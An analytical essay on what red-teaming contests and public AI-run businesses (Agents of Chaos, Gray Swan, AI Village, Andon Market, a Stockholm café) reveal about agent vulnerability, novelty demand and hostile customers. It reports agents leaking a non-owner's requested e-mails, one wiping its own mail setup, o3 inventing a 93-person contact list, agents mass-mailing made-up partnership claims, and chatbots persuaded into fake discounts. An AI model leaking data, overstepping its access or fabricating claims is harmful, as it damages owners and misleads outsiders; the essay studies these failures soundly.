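A red-teaming study does not have to count successes. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited members of their laboratory and other interested researchers to "break" a group of agents over two weeks, and twenty AI researchers took part. There was no prize, but some participants also co-wrote the paper, so a successful attack gave them something to publish.

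The six agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Each had an owner, an e-mail account and a computer of its own, and could run commands without asking. Most attackers were, or pretended to be, someone other than the agent's owner. One agent gave someone who was not its owner a list of 124 e-mails and the text of nine. The same agent wiped its own e-mail set-up to protect another person's secret, but the message containing it remained in the mailbox. The paper describes eleven cases in which agents failed and five in which they resisted, for example by refusing to help fake an e-mail.

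Its argument for drawing conclusions from such cases has four premises:

1. Showing that an agent is robust takes extensive evidence, because it has to hold up in all sorts of situations.
2. Showing that an agent is vulnerable takes only one serious failure under realistic conditions.
3. The researchers dealt with the agents under realistic conditions.
4. The agents failed seriously.

The failures Shapira and colleagues describe show that the agents were vulnerable. Unrepresentative counterparties don't weaken this conclusion, because it does not depend on how often such failures occur. The researchers say they did not aim to estimate failure rates. Calculating one from their eleven failures and five successes would be a mistake, since they chose which cases to describe.

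The third premise is the easiest to dispute. The agents had no restrictions on their tools, and some had full administrative control of their computers. Installation was difficult, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The agent that wiped its e-mail did so partly because nobody had given it a way to delete a single message. A company that set up its agent properly might never see that failure. The leaked e-mails are harder to blame on incomplete setup. The conditions were also realistic for hobbyists, who can run the same software on a personal computer, where it can access all their files by default.

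A single successful attack may be partly luck. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked, many failed on the same model they had originally broken. One success therefore shows that a model can fail, but not that an attacker could make it fail at will.

### From "it can happen" to "it will happen"

Shapira and colleagues say they encouraged attacks to match situations that public agents "will inevitably face". This is a prediction about deployment, and the counterexample argument can't support it by itself. For the prediction to hold, the deployed agent would have to share the weakness, and enough people would have to look for it.

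Weaknesses often carry over from one model to another, but mainly from stronger models to weaker ones. In tests by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. A failure in a weak agent may therefore be poor evidence that a stronger one would fail.

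The number of attackers matters just as much. Suppose an AI-run shop serves 100 people a day, one customer in 10,000 makes a serious attempt to defraud it, and 5 percent of those attempts work. The shop will face about four attempts a year and have a 17 percent chance of at least one loss. A chain of 1,000 such shops can expect about 180 losses a year. The prediction "it will happen" is therefore safe for the chain but probably wrong for any one shop in a given year. If only one customer in a million makes such an attempt, the chain can expect about two losses a year.

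Dziemian and colleagues argue that even low attack success rates are a serious risk when agents process thousands of outside messages a day, but this is true only if enough of those messages are attacks. If one message in 10,000 is an attack and 5 percent of attacks succeed, a contest can measure the 5 percent but not the one in 10,000, because it recruits its own attackers. Estimating how many hostile users deployed agents will face requires evidence about ordinary customers.

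Some decisions require only evidence that a failure is possible. If one failure could empty a company's bank account, it is sensible to limit what the agent can spend after a single counterexample, even if nobody knows how common fraudsters are. The owner can reasonably wait for an estimate of how often failures will happen when each would lose only a bag of chips.

### What paid and invited attackers miss

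Prize hunters and invited researchers have permission to attack, so they don't have to fear arrest. Experiments that rely on them probably overstate how many people would attack without permission, and how boldly. But some of the most damaging attackers would not enter a contest, or their main advantages would not help them there.

A patient fraudster might place small, honest orders for months and then use the resulting trust to get a large delivery on credit. *Agents of Chaos* lasted only two weeks. The later Gray Swan contest allowed one planted text and one agent turn, so it could not test whether an attacker could build trust over time. Freysa let attackers take their time but charged them for every message.

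A dishonest employee may be able to change the agent's instructions or approve its purchases, and knows which transactions the owner checks. Contest participants could read the agent's conversation, which gave them some of an insider's knowledge but none of the authority. Some attackers in *Agents of Chaos* worked alongside the agents' owners, but the study mainly tested whether outsiders could get an agent to act against its owner. A company also has to worry about people whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow.

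Someone with a very valuable attack would also have little reason to reveal it for a small prize. None of the ten leading participants won more than $9,262.44 in 2025, and the whole prize pool came to less than $3 per success. Gray Swan shares attacks with the companies whose models they broke, so a participant who submits one may lose the chance to use it again. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that OpenAI now offers nearly $172,000 for an exceptional critical flaw in its security. Gray Swan paid about that much for all 62,000 successes.

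Freysa was closer to a real theft in this respect, because the prize was the money the agent guarded. A player who saved a good attack for later could gain only a larger pot, and risked someone else winning first. But the contest showed only what people would do for up to about $47,000. An agent that controls millions could attract professionals who would not have bothered with Freysa.

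## Viewers and curious visitors as buyers, donors and helpers

Many people in public experiments wish the agent well, or at least enjoy dealing with it. They buy its T-shirts, give to its fundraiser or put up with a broken checkout because an AI is involved, which makes the agent look more successful than it would in ordinary use. This bias is hard to find in the records because a purchase made out of curiosity looks like any other sale, whereas an invented discount code or a forged PDF leaves a trace in the agent's messages.

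### What counts as novelty demand

Novelty demand means the purchases, gifts or attention that an agent receives because it is an AI or an experiment. A sale is ordinary demand if the customer would still have bought the item from a human manager with the same premises, goods, prices and opening hours, and no experiment. If she came in only because she had read that an AI runs the shop, her purchase is novelty demand, even if she likes what she bought.

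An AI manager can drive people away too. In field experiments, sellers lost business when they disclosed that a caller was a chatbot. If G is the number of customers who come because of the AI and L the number who stay away because of it, then

customers under the AI − customers under a human = G − L

Suppose a shop would have 100 customers a week under a human manager. An AI manager attracts 40 more people who are curious about it and puts off 30 of the original 100, so the shop has 110 customers and the AI seems slightly better than the human. If the curiosity wears off but the dislike remains, the shop will end up with 70.

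Ordinary marketing appeal differs from novelty demand because a human manager could also have created it. Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market in San Francisco, commissioned a mural and started a book club. If these bring people in, the agent has earned the sales. The same goes for good service, since customers who like being able to phone a shop at midnight would also like one with a human night shift. But no newspaper would have put a small gift shop on its front page if a human had managed it, so the sales that followed from that article are novelty demand. An agent that advertises being an AI shows some marketing skill, but it is using an attraction that a human manager doesn't have.

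The hard case is a shop whose lasting attraction is that an AI runs it. If tourists still come to see the AI shopkeeper in ten years, "novelty" is a poor word for the attraction, but the definition still applies because the shop would lose these visitors under a human manager. A forecast of that shop's profit should include their spending. A retail chain that wants to put agents in charge of a thousand ordinary shops should leave most of it out, since hardly anyone will travel to see an AI manager once they are common. The chain needs to know whether the attraction would last if many shops had AI managers, and it can't learn that from even ten years of steady sales in one shop.

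### The AI Village's donors and customers

In its review of 2025, AI Village credits its agents with several results that depended on people giving, buying or turning up:

| Result | Could people talk to the agents in the chat? | Agents and daily running time |
|---|---|---|
| About $2,000 for charity | Yes | 4 agents, 2 hours |
| 23 people at an event in a San Francisco park | Yes | 4 agents, 2 hours |
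| About $200 from merchandise | Yes at first, then no | 4 agents, 2 hours |
| 39 participants in a study the agents designed | No | 7 agents, 3 hours |
| 98 subscribers to one agent's blog in a week | No | 10 agents, 4 to 5 hours |

The difference between the $2,000 and the $200 does not measure the effect of closing the chat on the agents' income, because people give to charity and buy T-shirts for different reasons, and the merchandise contest began while the chat was still open. The review's list of key findings places the $200 after the closure, but its timeline puts the closure midway through the contest. The two later results also came from more agents, some of them newer models, and the agents worked longer each day.

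The organisers do not explain why they closed the chat. They say that human involvement helped with the early goals, and they don't describe viewers disrupting the agents. They do say that an agent disrupted the planning of the event. OpenAI's model o3 made up a list of 93 contacts, and the other agents believed it, which wasted more than eight hours. Since the list was made up, none of the 23 guests can have come from it. Viewers are the most likely source, since they could follow the preparations and talk to the hosts.

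The organisers call the later achievements almost fully autonomous, although viewers were often the customers. Both can be true, because an agent can design a T-shirt, build the website and write the advertisement without help, and still sell only to its fans. The review does not list these fans among its limitations, but they affect how far its sales figures apply elsewhere.

Viewers may also affect the Village's comparison of models. Claude Opus 4 won the merchandise contest with a profit of $126, against about $40 for its competitors. That gap is small enough that a few viewers with a favourite model could have produced it. This would be less of a problem in the Village's chess tournament, where viewers' preferences do not affect the moves.

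The blog is another hard case. Claude Opus 4.5 gained its 98 subscribers in a week, and the agents sent their followers forecasts of AI progress. Whatever the subject, readers may subscribe to see what an AI writes. If so, the author's identity is part of the product, and a human who published the same posts would be offering a different one.

People outside the audience were less welcoming. During two later goals, Claude agents tried to send about 300 e-mails to promote their work, most of them containing made-up claims about partnerships or users. Only dozens reached a real address. Some people who received unsolicited thank-you notes from the agents regarded them as spam. The contrast does not measure how much demand came from novelty, because people are less receptive to an unwanted e-mail than to a livestream they have chosen to watch. Strangers' replies would still be a better guide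 than viewers' responses to how an ordinary business might fare.

It is also unclear whether the $2,000 raised for the charity was new money. A viewer who gives $50 to the agents' fundraiser and $50 less to another charity raises the agents' total without increasing charitable giving overall.

### Visitors to Andon Market

Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026 and soon became famous. Its home page lists coverage by the *New York Times*, USA Today, NBC News and the local station KRON4. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, called the shop a marketing tool for Andon Labs and admitted that reporting on it served the company's interests.

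Some of the shop's customers came because of the AI. When a reporter from Axios visited, some people had made a special trip after hearing about the experiment, and others learned of it as they walked in. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a republished *New York Times* report, describes a couple visiting from Sydney who had used AI to plan their trip and meant to take their first robot taxi that afternoon.

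Curious visitors can also test the agent. Elliot Lee, a San Francisco resident who knew about the shop beforehand, told Axios that he had tried to "gaslight" Luna over its prices, but he failed with a $75 hoodie. Another visitor, writing in iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF*, bought something and thought about trying to break the agent's rules over the telephone. He decided against it because he was the only customer and two employees would have heard him. Employees who are strangers to the visitor may discourage such tricks, whereas colleagues in an office chat encourage them by enjoying them.

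At first the shop had no price tags, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna, the AI agent, what things cost. The founders told the *New York Times* that they wanted people to interact with the agent. *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, a German report by Schäfer based partly on *Der Spiegel*, attributes the idea to Luna and adds that the staff eventually defied the instruction and labelled the goods.

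The missing price tags probably changed who bought things. Someone who wants to hear the AI talk has a reason to pick up the telephone and ask the price, while someone who just wants a bar of soap may leave. Those who did ask were told $10 for the soap and $14 for a handful of pistachios. The arrangement therefore favored curious visitors and lost some of the ordinary customers the experiment could have learned from.

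According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), John Torous and Jill Noorily, two doctors who work in digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, tried to buy mugs in June. Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take payment. The doctors spent about two weeks exchanging e-mails with Luna, whose payment links failed and whose instructions contradicted each other. The mugs arrived broken. Few people who just needed a mug would have kept trying for that long. A purchase like this improves the agent's sales figures, but it is really evidence of how much trouble a curious customer will tolerate.

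Curiosity also affected who wanted to work for the agents. Computer science students applied to Andon Market because the job interested them, and Luna rejected them for lack of retail experience. In Stockholm, the advertisement for baristas at Andon Labs' café stated in its first line that an AI was doing the hiring. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that about 30 people applied, some with doctorates. Mona, the agent there, chose someone with four years' experience making coffee. Both agents seem to have judged applicants on relevant experience rather than enthusiasm for AI. An ordinary employer that used an agent to recruit could still expect a different pool of applicants.

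### "This only proves people find AI interesting"

Thirteen days after opening, Andon Market published *On Running a Real Business*, Luna's reply to sceptics on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The reply quotes the objection as "This only proves people find AI interesting, not that AI is good at business." Luna agreed that some customers came out of curiosity and said curiosity would not sustain a three-year lease. "The novelty brings people in once," it wrote, and quality would have to bring them back.

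In its reply, Luna concedes that the objection holds for now and makes a prediction. It also mentions growing revenue, but 13 days of growth is little evidence of repeat custom. Luna's statements are also weak evidence, because Moneywise reports that Luna explained to NBC why it stocked a particular tea, then e-mailed minutes later to say that the shop didn't sell tea.

Whether novelty can sustain a lease depends on how many people have yet to visit. Suppose 2,000 people within reach are curious about the shop, and each week a tenth of those who haven't been yet come in. The number of curious visitors in week t is

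200 × 0.9^(t − 1)

which gives 200 in the first week, 77 in the tenth and 14 in the twenty-sixth. If the shop also has 50 ordinary customers a week, curious people make up 80 percent of its customers at first and about 22 percent after half a year. By then the sales figures would be a fair guide to ordinary demand.

Now suppose that tourism and fresh headlines bring in 200 new curious visitors every week. The shop will keep getting 200 a week for as long as this lasts, even if none of them returns. Andon Market is in a city full of visitors interested in technology, and dismissing an employee brought it more publicity in August. Even if Luna is right that novelty brings each person in once, the shop could survive on first-time visitors.

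Total sales can't distinguish these cases, but the number of returning customers could. Card payments would make them fairly easy to count, and the shop took only cards when the iter.ca visitor went. Some customers may return for the AI, perhaps to see whether it has improved or to bring a friend. Routine purchases, such as a neighbour buying tea every Thursday, are better evidence of a good shop.

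A breakdown of sales by product would also help. Luna told Sherwood News that the shop's goods included tungsten cubes and its own branded merchandise. The Axios reporter thought most of the stock, apart from the branded items, was probably available on Amazon. A mug with Luna's logo is partly a souvenir of meeting an AI shopkeeper, while a customer who buys a board game may have wanted the game itself.

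### Two large payments at the Stockholm café

The café opened on 18 April 2026. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which draws on a post by Andon Labs, puts the café's revenue for the first fourteen days at 44,000 Swedish kronor, or about $4,659. It also describes two unusual deals, in which one customer paid $952 for 300 codes, each good for a free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

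Together the two payments come to $1,269. PYMNTS does not make clear whether the total includes them. If it includes both, they make up 27 percent of it, and everyone else spent about $242 a day. If it includes neither, everyone else spent about $333 a day.

It is also uncertain whether either payment was novelty demand. According to PYMNTS, the coffee buyer wanted to give coffee away, which he could have done at any café. The price, about $3.17 a cup, may simply have appealed to him. The start-up was buying publicity, and a pastry brings more of it in a café that reporters keep visiting. Novelty is therefore a plausible motive for the start-up, but local firms also sponsor things in ordinary cafés.

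Either way, with two deals this large, one fortnight's revenue is a poor forecast of the next fortnight's. The café was also paid for the coffee codes before it made the coffee. Anyone who used a code later would have added to the café's costs and to the number of people at the counter, but not to its revenue.

This affects the early customer counts. *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026), from the coffee trade site Qahwa World, estimated 50 to 80 customers a day and described many visitors as curious. Over fourteen days, that would be 700 to 1,120 visits. If people had used all 300 codes by then, 27 to 43 percent of those visits would have been for free coffee.

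### Sales after the first weeks

The café's sales held up into early May. An Associated Press report in Daily Sabah put them at more than $5,700 since the opening, roughly the same daily rate as in the first fortnight. By November, sales had fallen to fewer than 10 on most days, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

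That is a fall of more than 80 percent from 50 to 80 customers a day. The comparison is rough, since one purchase can serve a whole table and some of the early customers may have paid with a code. But the spring figures suggest that the average customer spent at most about $7. Even at $7 a sale, a November day with nine sales would have brought in $63, compared with at least $242 in April.

Either fading curiosity or bad management would explain this well. When a Nextgov/FCW columnist visited in June, most of the menu was unavailable, and Mona hadn't ordered any cinnamon buns. Andon Labs had also switched the agent from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT 5.5 to compare them, so the café did not have the same manager throughout. The sales figures would look the same whether customers came once to see the AI or gave up after finding no buns.

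It is also unclear how many of the early customers came out of curiosity. Many patrons found it amusing to visit an AI-run business, according to Daily Sabah, but they may still have come for the coffee. If most early customers did, fading curiosity would explain only a small part of the later fall.

Andon Market's figures do not show a similar collapse. Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss* gives the founders' early figures as about $2,000 in sales and $15,000 spent on stock. After about four months, according to Schäfer, the shop had taken about $25,000 for 800 products. That averages about $200 a day, so the early $2,000 equals about ten days of average sales. The early figure has no date, so it is unclear whether daily sales then rose or fell. Sales could also have been high in April and low in August without the four-month total showing it.

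The shop lost some sales because of staffing problems, not because of its customers. It closed for three days in April because Luna muddled the staff schedule. Later, an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts left it shut for hours at a time. Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and acted only after Andon Labs told it to look the policy up.

The shop has not made a profit, and The Next Web reports that Andon Labs never expected one. The $25,000 in revenue did not even cover the $26,000 cost of running the AI. Novelty demand presumably raised that revenue, so the shop would probably have lost more without free coverage in national newspapers, unless the AI put off more people than it attracted. But the store's lead employee, Felix Johnson, told Axios that "we're not pushing sales", so a more commercial shop might have done better with the same agent.

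The AI gets help from its owners as well as its fans. Schäfer reports that just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 was left after four months. Since the shop also took in $25,000 in revenue, it had spent about $63,000. Four months' rent at $7,500 a month and the AI bill come to $56,000, which leaves only $7,000 for stock, wages and everything else. The founders had already spent more than twice that on stock, so the balance can't include all the costs. Johnson told Axios that the backers would cover rent and operations for three years, which an ordinary shopkeeper would have to pay for from sales.

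## Do ordinary customers also test and exploit AI agents?

Curious visitors make an agent look more popular than it is, while staff and journalists who try to trick it may make it look easier to fool. Andon Labs has welcomed the tricksters as free safety testers. The best defence of relying on them is that a deployed agent will meet such people too:

1. Deployed agents meet people who try to exploit them.
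2. When one person succeeds, many others can copy the trick.
3. Hostile testers therefore represent deployment better than polite customers do.

The first premise is true if even a few real customers are hostile, but the conclusion depends on how many are. Suppose a share *a* of real customers is hostile. A trial with only hostile testers then overstates the hostile share by 1 − *a*, and a trial with only polite customers understates it by *a*. The hostile trial therefore gives a closer estimate of an average, such as profit per customer, only if more than half of real customers are hostile.

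Even a much smaller share of hostile customers matters to an owner who fears a single disaster. If a shop has 100 customers a day and one in a thousand is hostile, the chance of at least one hostile customer within a week is about 50 percent. A trial with only polite customers doesn't show how the agent would handle that person. The defence can therefore be right about disasters even if it is wrong about profit in the same shop.

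### Tricks and mistakes outside experiments

The best-known prank on a commercial chatbot began with someone who was thinking of buying a car. In 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer in California, was browsing the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville and noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. He asked it to write a Python script to see how general it was, and it did. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that his screenshots went viral after someone reposted them on X. Other people then tried to turn the chatbot against the dealer, and one got it to agree to sell a car for $1, though nobody got a car at that price. The post about that exchange drew over 20 million views, according to Colombia One.

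White was both an ordinary customer and a tester within a few minutes, so the two types can overlap. But he tested the chatbot out of curiosity, and the people who wanted to embarrass the dealer came after the publicity. Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, learned of the prank through an automatic alert about unusual traffic. It had then offered such chatbots for about six months, and its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, estimated that several hundred dealers used them. Attacks on this scale were evidently unusual, although such an alert would not detect a few people testing quietly.

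The pranks on Taco Bell's voice ordering system are weaker evidence of hostility. BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* (2025) reports that the man's order seemingly crashed the system. IBTimes UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's* describes the same order as a trick for reaching a human, which worked almost instantly. If so, the customer wanted normal service. In another clip, with more than 21.5 million views, a man makes an ordinary order for a large Mountain Dew, and the system keeps asking what he would like to drink with it.

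A British case from February 2026 supports the first premise much better. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a Reddit post by a small business owner whose website had a chatbot. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to invent a discount and keep raising it, until it produced a code for 80 percent off. The customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. According to dev.ua, the chatbot's first offer was 25 percent, and the customer later threatened to sue for the goods. Nobody had invited this customer to test the chatbot, and there was no apparent audience, but the customer stood to save thousands of pounds. The only evidence is the owner's account, but if it is accurate, the slow persuasion that worked on Claudius in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom also occurs in ordinary trade.

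Chatbots also make expensive mistakes with honest customers. In 2026 Zack Giacomelli, a funeral director, tried to sell his 2021 BMW back to a dealership in Toronto. An online representative called Quinn offered him $27,162.79. The Autopian reports that he asked for $28,000 "for the hell of it" and Quinn replied that this sounded reasonable. A salesperson then called to say Quinn was an AI and had made a mistake. The real price was about $20,000, according to Tarantas News' *A BMW dealer let an AI run negotiations*. Carscoops reported that the dealership honoured the original offer after the press took an interest.

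In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount later. The airline refused him the discount, so he took it to a tribunal and won. The University of Sydney (2026) cited the case as a precedent for pricing errors by the AI agent of Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain. A chatbot without a reliable link to a shop's current prices can quote outdated prices to any customer.

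| Case | What the customer did | What the business lost | What publicity did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet dealer, 2023 | Got a chatbot to offer a car for $1 | No car, but the use of its chatbot for a time | Brought in the pranksters |
| Taco Bell, 2025 | Ordered 18,000 waters, perhaps to reach a human | No reported loss of goods | Spread clips of pranks and malfunctions alike |
| British online shop, 2026 | Argued for an hour to get 80 percent off | The order and the owner's time | Nothing, since the owner posted about it afterwards |
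| BMW Toronto, 2026 | Made an ordinary counteroffer | About $7,000 | Helped to make the dealership pay |
| Air Canada, 2022 | Followed the chatbot's advice | Damages | No known part |

In both cases where a business had to pay, the customer was honest. This doesn't show that honest customers cost businesses more overall than dishonest ones, because people who cheat an agent and keep quiet about it don't appear in the news.

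### How far a trick spreads

The Chevrolet case supports the second premise, but only for about a day. White's screenshots attracted a crowd within hours, but Fullpath quickly shut down that dealer's chatbot. The Autopian tried Fullpath's chatbots about a day after the first posts and found them largely locked down. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that the same trick failed at Ford dealers. Even at Watsonville, Horwitz said, failures far outnumbered the successes that people posted, and some pranksters "were at it for hours". Business Insider reviewed some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused.

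When a trick for exploiting an AI agent becomes public, more people copy it, but the agent's owner also finds out and may block it by the next day. A secret trick can work for months but benefits only a few people. Copying does the most damage when many people learn a trick before the owner does, or when the owner can't block it quickly. Experimenters who leave a known weakness in place to see what happens give imitators more time than most businesses would.

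A viral post can also make the conclusion briefly true. If one in 100,000 of the 20 million views led to an attempt, there would be 200 attempts, probably more than the real enquiries a single dealer gets in a day. Hostile testers would then be representative of that day's visitors, though not of the previous week's.

### Exploiting and cheating machines

News stories can't show whether people treat an AI worse than they would treat a human in the same position. Researchers can test this by having people play the same game with a human or an AI. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used several such games, including a trust game. The first player can either end the game, which leaves both players with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then share, so that both get 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. A point was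 worth 2 cents, so betrayal earned the second player 60 cents more than sharing.

When a partner had trusted them, 75 percent of American players shared with a human, but only 34 percent shared with an AI. Mistrust doesn't explain the gap, because players expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it either, because players cooperated with AIs and humans at similar rates in another game, where letting down a cooperative partner would have cost them money. Players felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AIs.

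Everyone in these games knew it was an experiment, so the gap comes from knowing that the partner was an AI. Customers at Project Vend knew both that it was an experiment and that Claudius was an AI. If the result carries over to shops, Claudius would have received some of the same bad treatment in a shop that nobody regarded as an experiment. How much is uncertain, because each kind of knowledge may strengthen the effect of the other. For example, someone might feel free to exploit an AI in a game but hesitate to in a real shop.

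In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) studied lying in two experiments with 848 participants. In the first, people tossed a coin ten times at home and earned 2 Swiss francs for each successful toss they reported. Nobody could check the results. People who reported to a person by voice call turned an estimated 7.6 percent of their losing tosses into wins, compared with 23.4 percent for those who filled in an online form. The reported successes imply rates of about 12 percent for those who typed their results to a person and about 20 percent for those who reported to a recorded voice, which is close to the rate for the online form.

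In the second experiment, participants could choose between the form and a call. Those who had reported more successes in an earlier round, and so had probably cheated more, were more likely to choose the form. A machine can therefore attract dishonest people as well as encourage dishonesty. If a shop had one till run by a person and another run by an AI, more of its dishonest customers might choose the AI till.

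However, the machines in that study could not hold a conversation, and the first experiment dates from 2013 and 2014. A modern agent can question a suspicious claim. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar than when alone, if it signalled awareness of the situation.

### Newer experiments with mixed results

Later studies suggest that exploitation depends on the country, the conversation and how the agent behaves. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and found no significant difference in how players treated AIs and humans. Japanese players who exploited an AI reported much more guilt than Americans did (2.5 versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6).

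Unlike the AI in those games, an AI shopkeeper has an owner who loses money when customers cheat it. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, tested a similar arrangement in an online experiment with 3,552 people. ChatGPT made decisions for a real participant, who received the payoff. People still cooperated less than when participants made their own decisions, but the difference was fairly small. When people did not know whether a human or ChatGPT had decided, they behaved much as they did towards humans.

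Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required shops to tell customers when they are dealing with an AI. Days before it took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested different disclosures on British participants. Where such rules apply, ordinary customers will know that the seller is an AI.

Conversation may eliminate the gap between how much people cooperate with AI and with other people. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Without any chat, participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds. One conversation before the first round raised this to 84 percent. When players could chat before every round,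 they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a human, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

| Game | Cooperation with a human | Cooperation with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States (Karpus and colleagues) | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan (Karpus and colleagues) | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States (Karpus and colleagues) | 49% | 36% |
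| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan (Karpus and colleagues) | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, AI acting for a person (Dvorak and colleagues) | 56% | 49% |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, chat before every round (Anwar and Georgalos) | About 77% | 85% |

The players in the last row had a selfish reason to cooperate, because GPT-5.2 stopped cooperating with people who let it down, and for longer than humans did. This makes the result less reassuring for shops that sell by chat than it looks. The first Claudius was far more forgiving of customers who pressed it for discounts.

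An agent that never retaliates seems to invite exploitation. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* compared three kinds of agent over ten rounds, with a new partner and an exchange of messages in each round. People cooperated with fair agents about as much as with humans, but less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that if rules require AI systems to cooperate with every user, exploiting them "may become the rule". The number of customers who take advantage of an agent therefore depends partly on how the agent behaves. Polite customers might have become less polite once they discovered how readily Claudius gave in.

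### Customers who leave

Many people won't buy from a seller once they learn it is an AI. For *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not disclose they were AI sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7 percent. Customers considered the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosure had a weaker effect when it came late and among people with experience of AI.

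These were real sales calls, so the drop came from customers knowing they were talking to an AI, not from playing a part in a laboratory. Such a drop can also raise the share of hostile customers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 customers are cheats, and disclosure drives away 80 percent of the honest ones but none of the cheats. The same 10 cheats then make up almost 5 percent of the remaining 208 customers, up from 1 percent. The drop would probably be much smaller for a can of drink than for a financial product sold by telephone, and smaller now than in 2019, when fewer people had used a chatbot.

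### Testing with nothing to gain

People also test chatbots when there is nothing to win. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted over several weeks with an AI companion called Day, and 11 of them systematically tested what it could do. One told Day "I love you" to see whether it had human traits, another made up a story about a Spider-Man president to confuse it, and a third tried to catch it getting the current year wrong.

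Half of the participants is a high share, but it doesn't show how many customers would try to steal from a shop. None of these tests would have cost an owner anything. The participants also knew that they were talking to an AI and that researchers might read the conversations, and the study can't separate the effects of knowing each. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, and they included machine learning engineers and a doctoral student in human-computer interaction. Even a random sample of 22 people would be too small for a precise estimate, because the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 28 to 72 percent.

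Some participants became kinder over time. One stopped trolling because "it felt like I was being mean to someone", and another felt bad after Day claimed to have feelings. The Americans who exploited an AI in a single anonymous game felt little guilt of this kind. A regular customer who chats with the same agent every week may come to treat it better than a one-off visitor would, unless the agent keeps rewarding bad behaviour.

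### The missing share of hostile customers

The defence of hostile testers depends on what share of customers try to exploit deployed agents. The published accounts of the Chevrolet and Taco Bell cases don't give that share. Horwitz told Business Insider that normal shoppers don't behave like the pranksters, and that most people ask about things like a brake light or a service appointment. He could consult the logs, but he also sells the chatbots. Taco Bell reported two million successful orders at more than 500 restaurants. Even 2,000 pranks would be only about one per thousand successful orders, but the BBC doesn't say how many pranks or failed orders there were.

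The games can't establish how often customers try to exploit AI agents either. They offer players a clear choice between sharing and taking, with no penalty for taking. A customer has to think of a trick, be willing to use it and make the effort to try it. Suppose one customer in a hundred thinks of a trick, and one in ten of those willing to use it tries it. If 66 percent are willing, as with the AI in the American trust game, about one customer in 1,500 makes an attempt. If 25 percent are willing, as with the human partner, one in 4,000 does. The games may therefore help to estimate how much more often people exploit an AI than a human, but they provide almost no information about how many customers actually try.

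A viral post mainly affects the first step, because it tells people about a trick they would not have thought of. If half of the customers in this example had seen such a post, about one in 30 would try to exploit the AI. Staff at an AI company can think of such tricks without seeing a post.

Companies that have deployed AI agents could count how often customers try to trick them. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment on an online retail platform with 44,614 shoppers who had asked for help before buying. About two-thirds of them, nearly 30,000 people, got an AI chatbot. If one in a thousand had tried to trick it, its records would contain about 30 attempts. At that rate, office shops full of testers would be a poor guide to the profit an agent could make from ordinary customers. If the share were one in ten, the invented shop above would lose money even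 with ordinary customers.

### Refund rules, liability and staff

Businesses can reply that even a successful trick seldom costs them much, because they don't leave everything to the agent. The clearest example is the British shop, whose ordering system rejected the discount code. The customer instead paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments, and the owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. The chatbot had failed completely, but it could only make promises, and a separate system controlled what the customer had to pay.

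An identity check would not have helped there, since the customer did not need to impersonate anyone. These checks are useful against impostors, such as the people who posed as an Andon Labs employee on Slack, though in that case requiring human approval was enough to stop the sale.

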